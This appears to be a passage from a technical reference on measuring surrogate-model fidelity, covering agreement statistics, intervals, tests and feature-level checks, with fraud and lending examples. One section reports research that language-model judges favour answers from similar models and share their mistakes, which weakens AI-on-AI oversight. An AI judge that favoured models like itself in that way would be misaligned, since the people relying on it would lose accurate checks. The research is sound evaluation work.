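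Goel and colleagues did not use Cohen's kappa for two reasons. It does not adjust for accuracy, so two accurate models look similar because they have little room to disagree. It also needs labels with a fixed meaning, but "option B" means something different in every multiple-choice question, and shuffling the options would change how often a model chooses B even if it gave the same answers. The second reason does not apply to most surrogates. "Fraud", for example, means the same thing for every transaction, and it is useful to know how often the network predicts each label.

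CAPA also works with plain labels if the predicted label gets a probability of 1. With two labels, it is then identical to error consistency. On the telephone task, the accuracies of 65.3 and 63.3 percent give an expected agreement of

0.653 × 0.633 + 0.347 × 0.367/2 = 0.477,

and the agreement rate of 89.3 percent gives a CAPA of 0.80. This is a single figure where error consistency gave a wide range, although it assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly over the two remaining options, which may not be true of telephone faults.

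The version that uses probabilities treats near-ties more sensibly than the version that uses labels. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Their labels differ, but their predictions are almost the same. Calculated from the probabilities, their observed agreement is 0.50, about the same as for two models that both choose the first option, one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.51.

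This version has a serious problem as a measure of fidelity, though, because a perfect copy of an uncertain model doesn't get a perfect score. Suppose a network choosing between two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 on every input, and the surrogate reproduces these probabilities exactly. The observed agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is zero. Few networks are this uniform, but the same effect lowers the score of any faithful surrogate whose network is often unsure. To check a surrogate, it is safer to use CAPA with plain labels and compare the probabilities separately.

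Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study how language models check and teach one another. In one experiment, nine models judged other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, because more accurate models also resemble the judges more, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for it. One Qwen judge accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 against 41 percent).

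In another experiment, strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones gained more on tasks where the two models were less similar. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so a second model may miss the first one's errors. The judges were models released in 2024, and the results concern language models rather than trees or rule sets. But they show why discounting agreement for accuracy is useful. Someone who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes needs to know whether those mistakes overlap, and raw agreement is a poor guide because two accurate models will agree on most questions either way.

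### When a surrogate's user should want this discount

Error consistency or the share of repeated errors is the right measure for using a surrogate to find the network's mistakes, or for supporting a claim that a tree reveals something peculiar to the network. A tree that learned the task well from the true labels would also agree with an accurate network most of the time.

The discount removes agreement that matters to a user who needs to know what the network will decide. The lender replacing its approved network, for example, needs every decision to match, right or wrong. The discount could mislead such a user on the mushroom data in the previous section. The network there made no errors, so the tree's 98.3 percent agreement with it is exactly what their accuracies imply, and error consistency is zero. Every other imperfect surrogate of a perfect network also scores zero, even one that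 disagrees with it on only one input.

The discount also requires true labels, which the agreement rate does not. It needs enough errors to compare, and the promoter network was wrong on only about 44 cases. If the tree had repeated five more of those errors, its error consistency would have been 0.35 instead of 0.27.

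## Comparing surrogates and deciding whether agreement is high enough

Every measure of agreement, like the promoter tree's error consistency, is uncertain because it depends on which inputs happened to be in the test set. Readers need to know how large that uncertainty is before comparing a surrogate's agreement with another surrogate's or with a required minimum.

### Intervals for agreement and kappa

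The bank's first tree matched the network on 97.4 percent of 10,000 transactions. For a rate p measured on n independent inputs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of p. Here the standard error is √(0.974 × 0.026/10,000) = 0.0016, so the 95 percent interval is 97.4 percent plus or minus 0.3 points.

The tree's agreement on "fraud" is much less certain, because only the 300 transactions the network flagged count towards it. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/300) = 0.028, which gives 40 percent plus or minus 5.5 points. To narrow this to 3 points, the bank would need about 1,000 flagged transactions, or 34,000 in all. It can probably get them, since measuring agreement doesn't require true labels.

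This simple interval breaks down when the rate is close to 0 or 100 percent or there are very few inputs. The bank's second tree reproduced all 300 flags, so its standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate under which the observed result would not be surprising. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))]/(1 + z²/n).

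This gives 98.7 to 100 percent for the second tree's flags and 21 to 100 percent for the lender's rules, which agreed with the network on the only applicant they covered. It gives 34.6 to 45.6 percent for the first tree's 120 of 300 flags, almost the same as the simple interval.

Both intervals assume independent inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, a language model looked for planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models, three times each, and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs. The three runs on each prediction model always gave the same result, so they counted as one observation, and the Wilson interval was 80 to 99 percent. Treating all 72 runs as independent would have given 88 to 99 percent. If inputs come in groups of m whose results have correlation ρ, n inputs give as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the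 bank's 300 flagged transactions came from 100 cards with three each, and ρ were 0.5, they would be equivalent to 150 independent transactions, and the margin on the 40 percent would grow from 5.5 to 7.8 points.

A quick approximation to kappa's standard error treats chance agreement, E, as fixed and divides the standard error of the agreement rate by 1 − E. That gives 0.0016/0.0488 = 0.033, so the first tree's kappa is 0.47 plus or minus about 0.06. The full large-sample formula, which allows for variation in the label shares, gives a margin of 0.055.

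With the bootstrap, the bank doesn't need a separate interval formula for each measure. It draws 10,000 transactions at random from its test set, putting each one back before drawing the next and keeping each transaction's two labels together. It then calculates kappa, balanced agreement, F1 and any other measure it wants to report. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the values for each measure form its interval. If the transactions are grouped by card, the bank should draw whole cards instead of single transactions. The bootstrap fails where a cell of the table is empty. The second tree missed no flags, so every resample would also show 100 percent agreement on "fraud", and the Wilson interval is the better choice.

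### Variation across repeated extractions

These intervals describe one finished tree. If the bank extracted the tree again, with new artificial inputs or a different sample of training data, it would get a somewhat different tree and agreement rate. Across 20 such trees, all tested on the same 10,000 transactions, the agreement rate might range from 97.1 to 97.5 percent and agreement on "fraud" from 29 to 46 percent. Someone who uses only the first tree can ignore that spread, but a claim about the extraction method should include it. A claim about how well trees can reproduce fraud networks in general also requires retraining the network.

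The interval can therefore depend on what the researcher repeats. The language model in the clinical study also wrote surrogates, whose average R-squared was 0.017 higher than that of surrogates fitted by an analyst. The interval for this difference was 0.016 to 0.018 when the bootstrap varied only the runs on each model, and 0.012 to 0.022 when it varied the models too.

The agreement rate doesn't show whether repeated extractions would produce the same tree. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) used artificial inputs to extract a tree 100 times from the same random forest. Their method keeps generating inputs at each split until a fresh batch would very probably lead to the same split, or until it reaches a cap. Agreement with the forest averaged about 95 percent whether the cap was 10,000 or a million inputs per split, but all 100 trees had the same structure only with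 the cap of a million. On a depression questionnaire, with a cap of 500,000, they got the same tree in 86 of 100 extractions. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) repeated the method 100 times on breast cancer data, with trees at most three levels deep, and found no stable structure.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, measure this kind of stability with the Rand index. They run the same inputs through two trees and calculate the share of all possible input pairs that both trees send to the same end point or both trees separate. Because the number of end points affects the index, they compare only trees of equal size. A bank whose investigators will read the tests in the tree should report such a figure. If the bank will only use the tree's labels, the spread of the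 agreement rates is enough.

### Comparing two surrogates with McNemar's test

Suppose the bank has a rival tree, B, that matches the network on 97.1 percent of the same transactions, compared with 97.4 percent for the first tree, A. Each rate has a margin of about 0.3 percentage points. Both trees labelled the same transactions, and on most of them either both matched the network or neither did, so the rates should not be compared as if they came from separate samples. That comparison would give a difference of 0.3 plus or minus 0.45 percentage points, a range that includes zero.

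| | B matches the network | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the network | 9,650 | 90 |
| A doesn't | 60 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the 150 transactions on which exactly one tree matched the network. If the trees were equally faithful, these should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The statistic is

(90 − 60)²/(90 + 60) = 900/150 = 6.0,

and a difference at least this large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.014. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives about 0.018 and is safer when fewer than about 25 inputs separate the trees. The paired interval for the difference is 0.3 plus or minus 0.24 points. Tree A is therefore probably more faithful, by somewhere between 0.06 and 0.54 points, which may be too little to matter to anyone.

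When one label dominates, McNemar's test, like the agreement rate, can hide poor agreement on the rare label. For the bank's original two trees, the statistic is 6.2 to 8.6, depending on how many false flags they share, and the result favours the first tree. Yet among the transactions that the network flagged, the second tree matched the network on 180 that the first tree missed, and the first tree matched none that the second missed. The bank should run the test separately for each of the network's labels. To compare kappas, it can bootstrap the transactions, calculate both kappas on each resample and look at the interval for their difference.

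McNemar's test compares two trees on one dataset. To compare extraction methods, researchers can treat each dataset as one observation. Johansson and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same method. Across 25 datasets, two methods of extracting trees from neural networks had average test fidelities of 88.3 and 88.2 percent, and the difference was not significant.

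### What to measure the surrogate against

The constant surrogate shows what agreement costs nothing to achieve. Two further reference models help to explain where the rest comes from. One is a tree of the same size, grown by the same algorithm from the true labels and then scored against the network. The other is a second network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For the bank, the results might look like this (the last two rows are invented for illustration):

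| Model scored against the network | Agreement rate | Agreement on "fraud" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant surrogate | 97.0% | 0% | 0 |
| First tree | 97.4% | 40% | 0.47 |
| Tree trained on the true labels | 97.2% | 30% | 0.38 |
| Second network | 98.6% | 78% | 0.76 |

The tree trained on the true labels was fitted without the network's predictions, so its 30 percent comes from both models having learned the same task. Fitting the tree to the network's labels added only 10 points. If the two trees had scored the same, the surrogate might still describe the network well, but its rules would not be evidence of anything specific to that network. Kozielski and colleagues found similarly small gains for random forests and boosted trees.

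The second network shows how much of the first network's behaviour retraining reproduces. It reproduces 78 percent of the fraud flags, so the tree misses a large part of what the bank's data and training method reliably produce. If the second network had reproduced only 45 percent, the tree's 40 percent would look better, and many of the flags it missed would probably depend on the random start. The bank can check this by counting how many of the tree's 180 missed flags the second network also misses.

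A surrogate can match the first network more closely than a retrained network does, because it learns from the first network's labels, including any quirks. The second network's score is therefore not an upper limit. The surrogate's errors still matter even if the second network disagrees with the first just as often. A customer whose payment the first network blocked needs an explanation of that decision, even if another network would have approved the payment.

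### Agreement against tree size

A larger tree can usually match the network more often, so an agreement rate means little without the size of the tree. Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, present a tool in which users collapse branches of a surrogate and watch its fidelity change. For a neural network trained on FICO credit-risk data, they report:

| Maximum depth | Nodes | Fidelity |
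|---|---|---|
| 6 | 101 | 94.2% |
| 8 | 203 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 291 | 99.3% |
| 12 | 319 | 99.9% |
| 14 | 325 | 100% |

Going from 101 to 203 nodes gains 3.5 points, or 0.034 points per extra node. The next step gains only 0.018 per node. *Context-Adaptive Inference* expresses this trade-off as a single quantity to minimise, the surrogate's lack of fidelity plus a constant λ times its complexity. If a reader thinks an extra node is worth adding only when it gains at least 0.025 points, then λ is 0.025 and the 203-node tree is the best of these five. Choosing λ still requires a judgement about the reader, but it makes that judgement explicit.

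The table probably overstates the fidelity of large trees. Di Castro and Bertini do not describe any separate test inputs, and their trees reached perfect fidelity for every combination of model and dataset they tried. The plain trees in Kopanja and colleagues' study also reached perfect fidelity when scored on the inputs used to build them. On held-out inputs, fidelity usually levels off below 100 percent as the tree grows, and it may fall once the tree starts fitting individual cases.

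The bank can plot agreement on held-out inputs against tree size, with one curve for overall agreement and one for each label. If a curve flattens early, the bank can choose the smallest tree whose agreement is within one standard error of the best, then measure that tree on fresh inputs. An early plateau at a low level suggests that the tree needs different tests rather than more nodes of the same kind, or that most disagreements are near-ties, as in the elevator experiment. If the curve is still rising at the largest size anyone would read, the reported rate mostly reflects the size limit. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) allows growth to stop at either a target mismatch with the original model or a number of nodes that suits the purpose. Reports should state which rule applied.

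The number of nodes isn't always the right measure of size. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* cites Freitas's argument that fewer rules don't necessarily make a model easier to understand, and a proposed measure based on how many conditions a person has to read for one prediction. In the 325-node tree, a person has to follow at most 14 tests to explain a single credit decision, but has to read all 325 nodes to understand the whole network.

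### Why there is no general cut-off

Under a rule such as "at least 90 percent", very different results count the same. Johansson and colleagues used one extraction method with the same settings on 25 two-label datasets, and average test fidelity ranged from 71.5 to 98.1 percent. About half the datasets would have passed at 90 percent. The highest figure came from the smallest trees, which had an average size of 6.4, compared with 41.8 over all the datasets. Either that network's behaviour was very simple or it gave nearly every case the same label, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

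The costs of the disagreements are a better basis for deciding whether a surrogate is good enough. Suppose a bank wants a tree to take over whenever the network is offline. It estimates that missing one of the network's flags costs $200 on average, after allowing for the network's false alarms, and that a false flag costs $5 for a phone call. Per 10,000 transactions, the constant surrogate would cost 300 × $200 = $60,000. The first tree would cost 180 × $200 + 80 × $5 = $36,400, and the second would cost 320 × $5 = $1,600. If the bank can accept a cost of up to $2,000, only the second tree is good enough, although it has the lowest agreement rate of the three.

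For an investigator reading the tree to learn what the network flags, false flags are just as misleading as missed ones, and the bank might require that the network also flag at least 55 percent of the cases the tree flags. The first tree's precision is 60 percent (120 out of 200), but the Wilson interval is 53 to 67 percent, so the test hasn't shown that the tree meets the requirement. The bank should compare the interval's lower limit with the minimum, or collect more data.

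Where the disagreements fall matters because a tree with a mediocre overall agreement rate can be reliable in the part a user needs. *Context-Adaptive Inference* advises flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. The simplest estimate of a leaf's fidelity is the share of its training inputs that have its label, but Johansson and colleagues found this too high by 6 percentage points on average and by 19 on the worst dataset. They correct the estimates by holding back a third of the training inputs and having the network label them, which gives each leaf an interval for its fidelity.

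In the enzyme study, one leaf of the tree covers molecules that dissolve poorly in fat and predicts no inhibition, with a fidelity interval of 96.1 to 100 percent. Another leaf has an interval of 45.1 to 65.6 percent and is labeled "indecisive" instead of being given a prediction. A chemist can therefore rely on the first rule as a description of the network and ignore the second. A single fidelity figure for the whole tree would hide this difference. When averaged within each of the 25 benchmark datasets, the intervals always contained the observed fidelity.

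### What researchers have accepted as adequate

In *Petal-X*, Rojo, Lamqaddam and colleagues (2024) call the choice of fidelity measure and the level of fidelity required the two "major decisions" in evaluating a surrogate. They wanted to explain SCORE2, a European formula for ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, with a weighted sum of four risk factors. Doctors already use printed charts that approximate the formula, so the researchers required their surrogate to be about as faithful as the charts. They measured fidelity with Spearman's correlation, which compares how two models rank people by risk. The surrogate scored 0.969 for men and 0.964 for women, compared with 0.947 and 0.949 for the charts.

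An approximation that people already trust is a sensible minimum standard for agreement, but this comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers fitted and scored the surrogate on the same 1,762 people, which gives it some advantage over the charts, though probably a small one because it has only four coefficients for each sex. More seriously, ranks ignore the size of the risk, so a surrogate that doubled everyone's risk would have a perfect Spearman correlation. For a person with the lowest value of every risk factor, this surrogate gives a risk of zero, while SCORE2 gives 0.7 percent for women and 1.3 percent for men. That difference is small, but a doctor who quotes the number to a patient needs a measure that would reveal a large one.

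*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* set its threshold before training any models. The surrogates' R-squared had to average at least 0.95 and be no more than 0.02 below that of the analyst's surrogates. They passed, with an average of 0.976 across four kinds of model. For the neural networks alone, the average was 0.941, which is below the required 0.95 but above the 0.925 of the analyst's surrogates.

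Other work gives less justification. Di Castro and Bertini suggest that users could give up 4 to 6 points of fidelity to save 160 to 240 nodes, but they don't link that loss to the consequences of a wrong explanation. SAS's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anti-Money Laundering* (2025) is a software vendor's guide for banks that have to justify their alerts to regulators. It recommends surrogates for drawing "some generalizations" about a model, but its section on them sets no minimum fidelity.

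### Guarantees for extracted rules

*Rule Extraction with Guaranteed Fidelity* (Johansson, König and colleagues, 2014) aims to guarantee fidelity instead of only measuring it. It uses conformal prediction to keep the rate of disagreement below a level that the user chooses. The surrogate returns a set of labels instead of a single one. To build these sets, the user has the network label some calibration inputs that were not used to grow the tree. Each calibration input gets a score for how unusual its label is at the end point it reaches in the tree, for example one minus the share of training inputs there with that label. If the user chooses a level of 5 percent, the set for a new input includes every label whose score is not among the most unusual 5 percent. On average, the set then contains the network's label at least 95 percent of the time. All three versions tested kept disagreement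 within the chosen level on 27 datasets.

A tree can meet a 95 percent guarantee even if its agreement rate is below 95 percent. With two labels, a set that contains both is always correct but uninformative, so a poor tree can meet the guarantee by returning many such sets. *Interpretable and specialized conformal predictors* (2019) therefore treats set size as the main measure of quality. The guarantee also requires calibration inputs from the same population as the new ones, so it may fail if fraud patterns change.

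This guarantee can also be misleading when one label dominates. The network labels 97 percent of the bank's transactions "legitimate", so a surrogate that always returned the set containing only "legitimate" would satisfy the guarantee without reproducing any of the network's fraud flags. Calibrating separately on the inputs the network labels "fraud" and those it labels "legitimate" fixes this by giving each label its own 95 percent guarantee.

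Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, calculate in advance how many training inputs a tree needs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". If a tree matches the opaque model on all m training inputs, it will have a fidelity of at least 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε,

where |H| is the number of trees the method could have produced. For at least 80 percent fidelity with 90 percent probability, they needed 132 inputs for trees with three tests and 329 for trees with 18. They applied this to language models that fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about people with various occupations, birth periods and places.

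The proof assumes that some tree under consideration reproduces the model exactly, which is rarely true of a small tree and a large network. A test on held-out inputs doesn't need this assumption and takes far less work once the tree exists. If the tree's true fidelity were below 80 percent, the probability of it matching the model on 11 fresh inputs in a row would be less than 0.8¹¹, or about 9 percent. So 11 matches out of 11 support the same claim. This experiment had only 360 possible sentences, so the researchers could also have found the tree's exact fidelity by testing it on all of them.

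### A reporting template

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, put fidelity, uncertainty and stability side by side when they summarise a model that predicts numbers. A report on a surrogate for a classifier can do the same in about a dozen lines. Here is the bank's for its first tree, with 95 percent intervals and the illustrative figures from above:

| | Surrogate: fraud | Surrogate: legitimate | Total |
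|---|---|---|---|
| Network: fraud | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Network: legitimate | 80 | 9,620 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Show investigators what the network flags |
| Minimum, set before the test | 70% agreement on "fraud" and 55% precision |
| Test inputs | 10,000 real transactions, not used to grow or choose the tree |
| Labels | Network's threshold as used in practice; the tree covers every input |
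| Size of the surrogate | Number of tests, greatest depth, and how the bank chose them |
| Agreement rate | 97.4% (97.1 to 97.7) |
| Agreement on "fraud" | 40% (34.6 to 45.6) |
| Agreement on "legitimate" | 99.2% (99.0 to 99.3) |
| Precision for "fraud" | 60% (53 to 67) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.52) |
| Reference agreement rates | Constant 97.0%, tree from true labels 97.2%, second network 98.6% |
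| 20 repeated extractions | Agreement 97.1 to 97.5%, on "fraud" 29 to 46% |
| Decision | Not adequate: the tree misses too many of the network's flags |

Readers can calculate any of the corrected measures from the agreement table. To compare the tree with a later one using McNemar's test, they also need the two labels for each transaction. The bank can publish these labels without the customers' data as long as it keeps the test inputs and their order fixed.

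## What a high agreement rate does not show

The bank's report on its fraud tree compares only the tree's labels with the network's. The two can label nearly every transaction the same way while depending on different features. Investigators who use the tree's tests to explain the network's labels may therefore be wrong about which features those labels depend on and how the labels would change if those features changed.

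### Same labels, different features

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a minimal example with two perfectly correlated features, x₁ and x₂. The opaque model outputs 1 if x₂ is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs 1 if x₁ is at least zero. If the two features always have the same value, the agreement rate is 100 percent, even though the models use different features. If the features later become independent and each is at least zero half the time, agreement drops to 50 percent and kappa from 1 to 0.

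An imperfect correlation can have nearly the same effect. If the two features are jointly normal (bell-shaped) and centred on zero, with correlation ρ, the agreement rate is

F = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A correlation of 0.95 gives 90 percent agreement, and 0.99 gives 95.5 percent.

Suppose the lender's network labels applicants "default" when their monthly repayments exceed 30 percent of their income, while a surrogate does so when their total debt exceeds 40 percent of their yearly income. If most loans run for similar periods, the two might agree on 97 percent of applicants. The lender then opens its service to homeowners, who have large debts but modest monthly repayments. If homeowners make up a fifth of applicants and the models agree on only 10 percent of them, the overall agreement rate falls to 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 80 percent.

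The surrogate can mislead people even when its agreement rate is high. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change would conclude from the tree that they have to reduce their total debt, when spreading the same debt over more years would have changed the network's label.

Ordinary held-out inputs don't reveal this, because they contain the same correlation. The lender has to break it, for example by shuffling the monthly repayments among the test applicants while leaving everything else unchanged. This will change many of the network's labels but none of the tree's. Like some of TREPAN's artificial inputs, some shuffled applicants will have impossible combinations of features, so the test identifies which features each model responds to but doesn't estimate fidelity.

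Two models that agree on every possible input also respond identically to every change of input. Models with different reasons, as defined here, must therefore give different labels on some input, though perhaps only on inputs missing from the test set. With two labels, the models respond differently to a change if they disagree on either the original input or the altered one, but not both. If they agree on a share F of the original inputs and F′ of the altered ones, they respond differently on a share of at least |F − F′| and at most (1 − F) + (1 − F′). For agreement rates of 97 and 80 percent, that share is between 17 and 23 percent.

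Lakkaraju and colleagues prove a similar upper limit for models that output numbers. Their method looks for the surrogate with the highest fidelity under the worst of many small shifts in a few features. In tests on health care, criminal justice and education data, its surrogates lost less fidelity than those of earlier methods when the population changed, for example from one county's patients to another's. They were also at least as faithful on the original population.

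A surrogate's dependence on a feature doesn't establish that the model depends on it too, as a dispute over criminal justice software illustrates. Many US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race even with age and criminal history included, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and that COMPAS seems to use its inputs in a nonlinear way. A linear model could then use race to approximate nonlinear effects it can't represent. The surrogate therefore can't show whether COMPAS uses race, and because the program is proprietary, outsiders can't easily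 find out by changing one input and running it again.

A surrogate can agree closely with a model and still leave out a feature that people would object to the model using.

### Eleven language models on the same questions

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured agreement on answers separately from agreement on reasons. They wanted to know whether researchers can study an open language model in place of one available only through a company's interface. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 short passages, each with a true-or-false question.

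For each question, they recorded a model's log-odds, which is the log of the probability it gave to "true" minus the log of the probability it gave to "false". A large positive number means a confident "true", and zero means the model gave both answers equal probability. Prediction fidelity is the r-squared of a straight-line fit between two models' log-odds.

Attribution fidelity measures whether two models make their predictions for the same reasons. One sentence of the prompt was deleted at a time, and the change in each model's log-odds was recorded. Attribution fidelity is the r-squared between the two models' changes over 27,516 such deletions. It is high if deleting the same sentences changes both models' log-odds in the same direction and by proportionate amounts.

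Over all 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451, and prediction fidelity was higher for every pair. The match in attributions is real, because shuffling one model's movements among comparable sentences reduced the median to 0.175. It is also partial, because random variation between runs of the same model would have allowed a median of at least 0.913.

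The comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 is not straightforward. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 among questions whose true answer is "true" and 0.35 among the others. Much of the 0.66 came from both models usually answering correctly. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose two models' log-odds average +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and are otherwise unrelated. If both answers are equally common, the correlation is zero among questions with the same answer, but over all questions it is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which gives an r-squared of 0.64.

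The same thing happened across all the models. The table gives medians over the 55 pairs.

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| True answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| True answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

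Attribution fidelity hardly changes across the first three rows, because each movement is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so a general shift between true and false statements cancels out. The last two rows exclude all log-odds on the wrong side of zero. This narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower r-squared, so these rows exaggerate the reversal.

The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that models agree more on answers than on reasons, but much better evidence that a high overall agreement rate can come mostly from both models answering correctly.

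The match between models was much worse when Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, with median attribution fidelity falling to 0.168. It also varied between questions when they used Qwen 2.5-14B to find the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent by chance and 63 percent for counting shared words. On the remaining questions, it was right 47 percent of the time.

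Prediction fidelity was still a good guide for choosing a stand-in, because pairs with higher prediction fidelity also tended to have higher attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94). Similar internal workings were a poor guide. The open models distributed their attention (how much each part of the text feeds into the next step of the computation) in nearly the same way, but one model's attention accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in how deletions changed another's log-odds.

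### What carries over to trees and rules

Neither 0.718 nor 0.451 is a benchmark for a surrogate tree. The experiment used one language model to stand in for another, and the models were trained separately. A tree learns from the network's own labels, so it might match the network more closely. The experiment also measured r-squared on log-odds, which is different from the rate at which labels agree. If one model's log-odds were always exactly 3 higher than another's, r-squared would be 1, but the two would give different labels whenever the lower log-odds were between −3 and 0.

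Earlier in this reference, two models that were each 95 percent accurate and made independent mistakes had a kappa of 0.81. Their kappa would be zero if it were calculated separately for the inputs with each true label. A bank that knows which transactions were fraudulent can make the same calculation for its tree and network. A large drop in kappa means that much of their agreement comes from both being right.

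The lender can also adapt the deletion test to loan applications by replacing one feature's value with another applicant's and counting how often each model's label changes. A tree with three tests uses at most three features, so changing the others never changes its label. If the network adds up small effects from twenty features, no tree of that size can reproduce how the network reaches its labels, however often the two models' labels match.

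### Checks of internal fidelity

Dembinsky and colleagues list a separate group of measures for comparing how two models reach their predictions. Only three papers in their review fall into this group, compared with 34 for output faithfulness. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) calls similarity in how models reach their predictions "internal fidelity" and mentions it as a way to evaluate surrogates.

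One check compares feature attributions, numbers that divide credit for a single prediction among the features. SHAP, the best-known method, divides up the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. The researcher runs SHAP on the network and the surrogate for the same inputs, lists the k most important features for each, and averages the overlap. If the network's top three features for an applicant are monthly repayments, income and missed payments, and the tree's are total debt, income and missed payments, the overlap for that applicant is two thirds.

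Like the agreement rate, this overlap needs a baseline. Two random choices of k features out of d overlap by k/d on average. With k = 3, that is 60 percent if there are five features and 6 percent if there are fifty, so an overlap of two thirds could be unremarkable or very good.

Attributions can also be wrong. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites a proof that widely used attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Correlated features are a more specific source of error, because some versions of SHAP estimate the effect of a missing feature from the features that remain. If a network uses monthly repayments and ignores total debt, but debt predicts repayments well, such a version still gives debt credit for the network's label. A rule set that uses debt then overlaps well with the attributions, even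 though the check should expose its use of a feature the network ignores.

Another check compares counterfactuals, small changes to an input that would change its label. For an applicant whose repayments are 35 percent of income and whose debt is 45 percent, the network's label might change if repayments fell to 30 percent, and the tree's might change if debt fell to 40 percent. If the counterfactuals are usually similar, the two models probably have similar decision boundaries.

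The lender can also apply the tree's suggested change to the network's input and count how often the network's label changes. The lender must decide which other inputs to change with it, since paying off debt, for example, normally lowers monthly repayments too. Changing both shows whether following the suggestion would change the label, while changing debt alone shows whether the network uses debt.

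All these checks compare one model with another. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) treats the match between the surrogate's forecasts and the original model's as only a first sanity check. To compare attributions with a known answer, it also added an artificial price feature with a known effect to its forecasting data. The surrogate's SHAP values for that feature had a correlation of 0.961 with the true effect. This is encouraging, but the paper warns against assuming that attributions for the original features are as accurate. An added feature with one clean effect is easier to recover than several correlated features.

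### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin argues that surrogate explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because if an explanation matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent. Rudin concludes that if people can't tell whether a particular explanation is wrong, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

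A high agreement rate does not show which cases the tree and the network label differently. Anyone who can run both on a case can check whether their labels match, and can discard the tree's explanation if they don't, but someone who has only the tree cannot make this check.

The objection is stronger for the 90 percent of cases where the labels match, because some of those explanations may give the right label for the wrong reason, as with debt and repayments, and comparing labels doesn't reveal which. At least 10 percent of the explanations are therefore wrong, and the true share could be much higher. Rudin considers this the more important problem and suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would suit most surrogate trees whose only published test is an agreement rate.

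Oh replies that science depends on simplified models that are literally false. A completely accurate account of a complex network would be as hard to understand as the network, so any useful account has to leave something out. It is still useful if people know where and how it is wrong and if it comes with clear limits on where it applies. Oh concedes that the paper does not give measurable criteria for these limits.

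An investigator can use per-class agreement, precision and the fidelity of individual leaves to see where a tree's labels match the network's, and so which of its rules to rely on. Fidelity is also worth measuring by demographic group, since Balagopalan and colleagues found gaps of up to 7 percent between groups and fidelity up to 21 percent below average for disadvantaged ones. It is harder to find where the tree's reasons differ from the network's, because that requires one of the checks of internal fidelity.

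Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. It can give doctors a functional understanding, including the ability to predict how changing the input will change the output. They cite a study in which radiologists worked with an AI system and could see which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. Their accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher than that of the system alone. They also acknowledge studies in which explanations made teams perform worse or rely too much on the AI.

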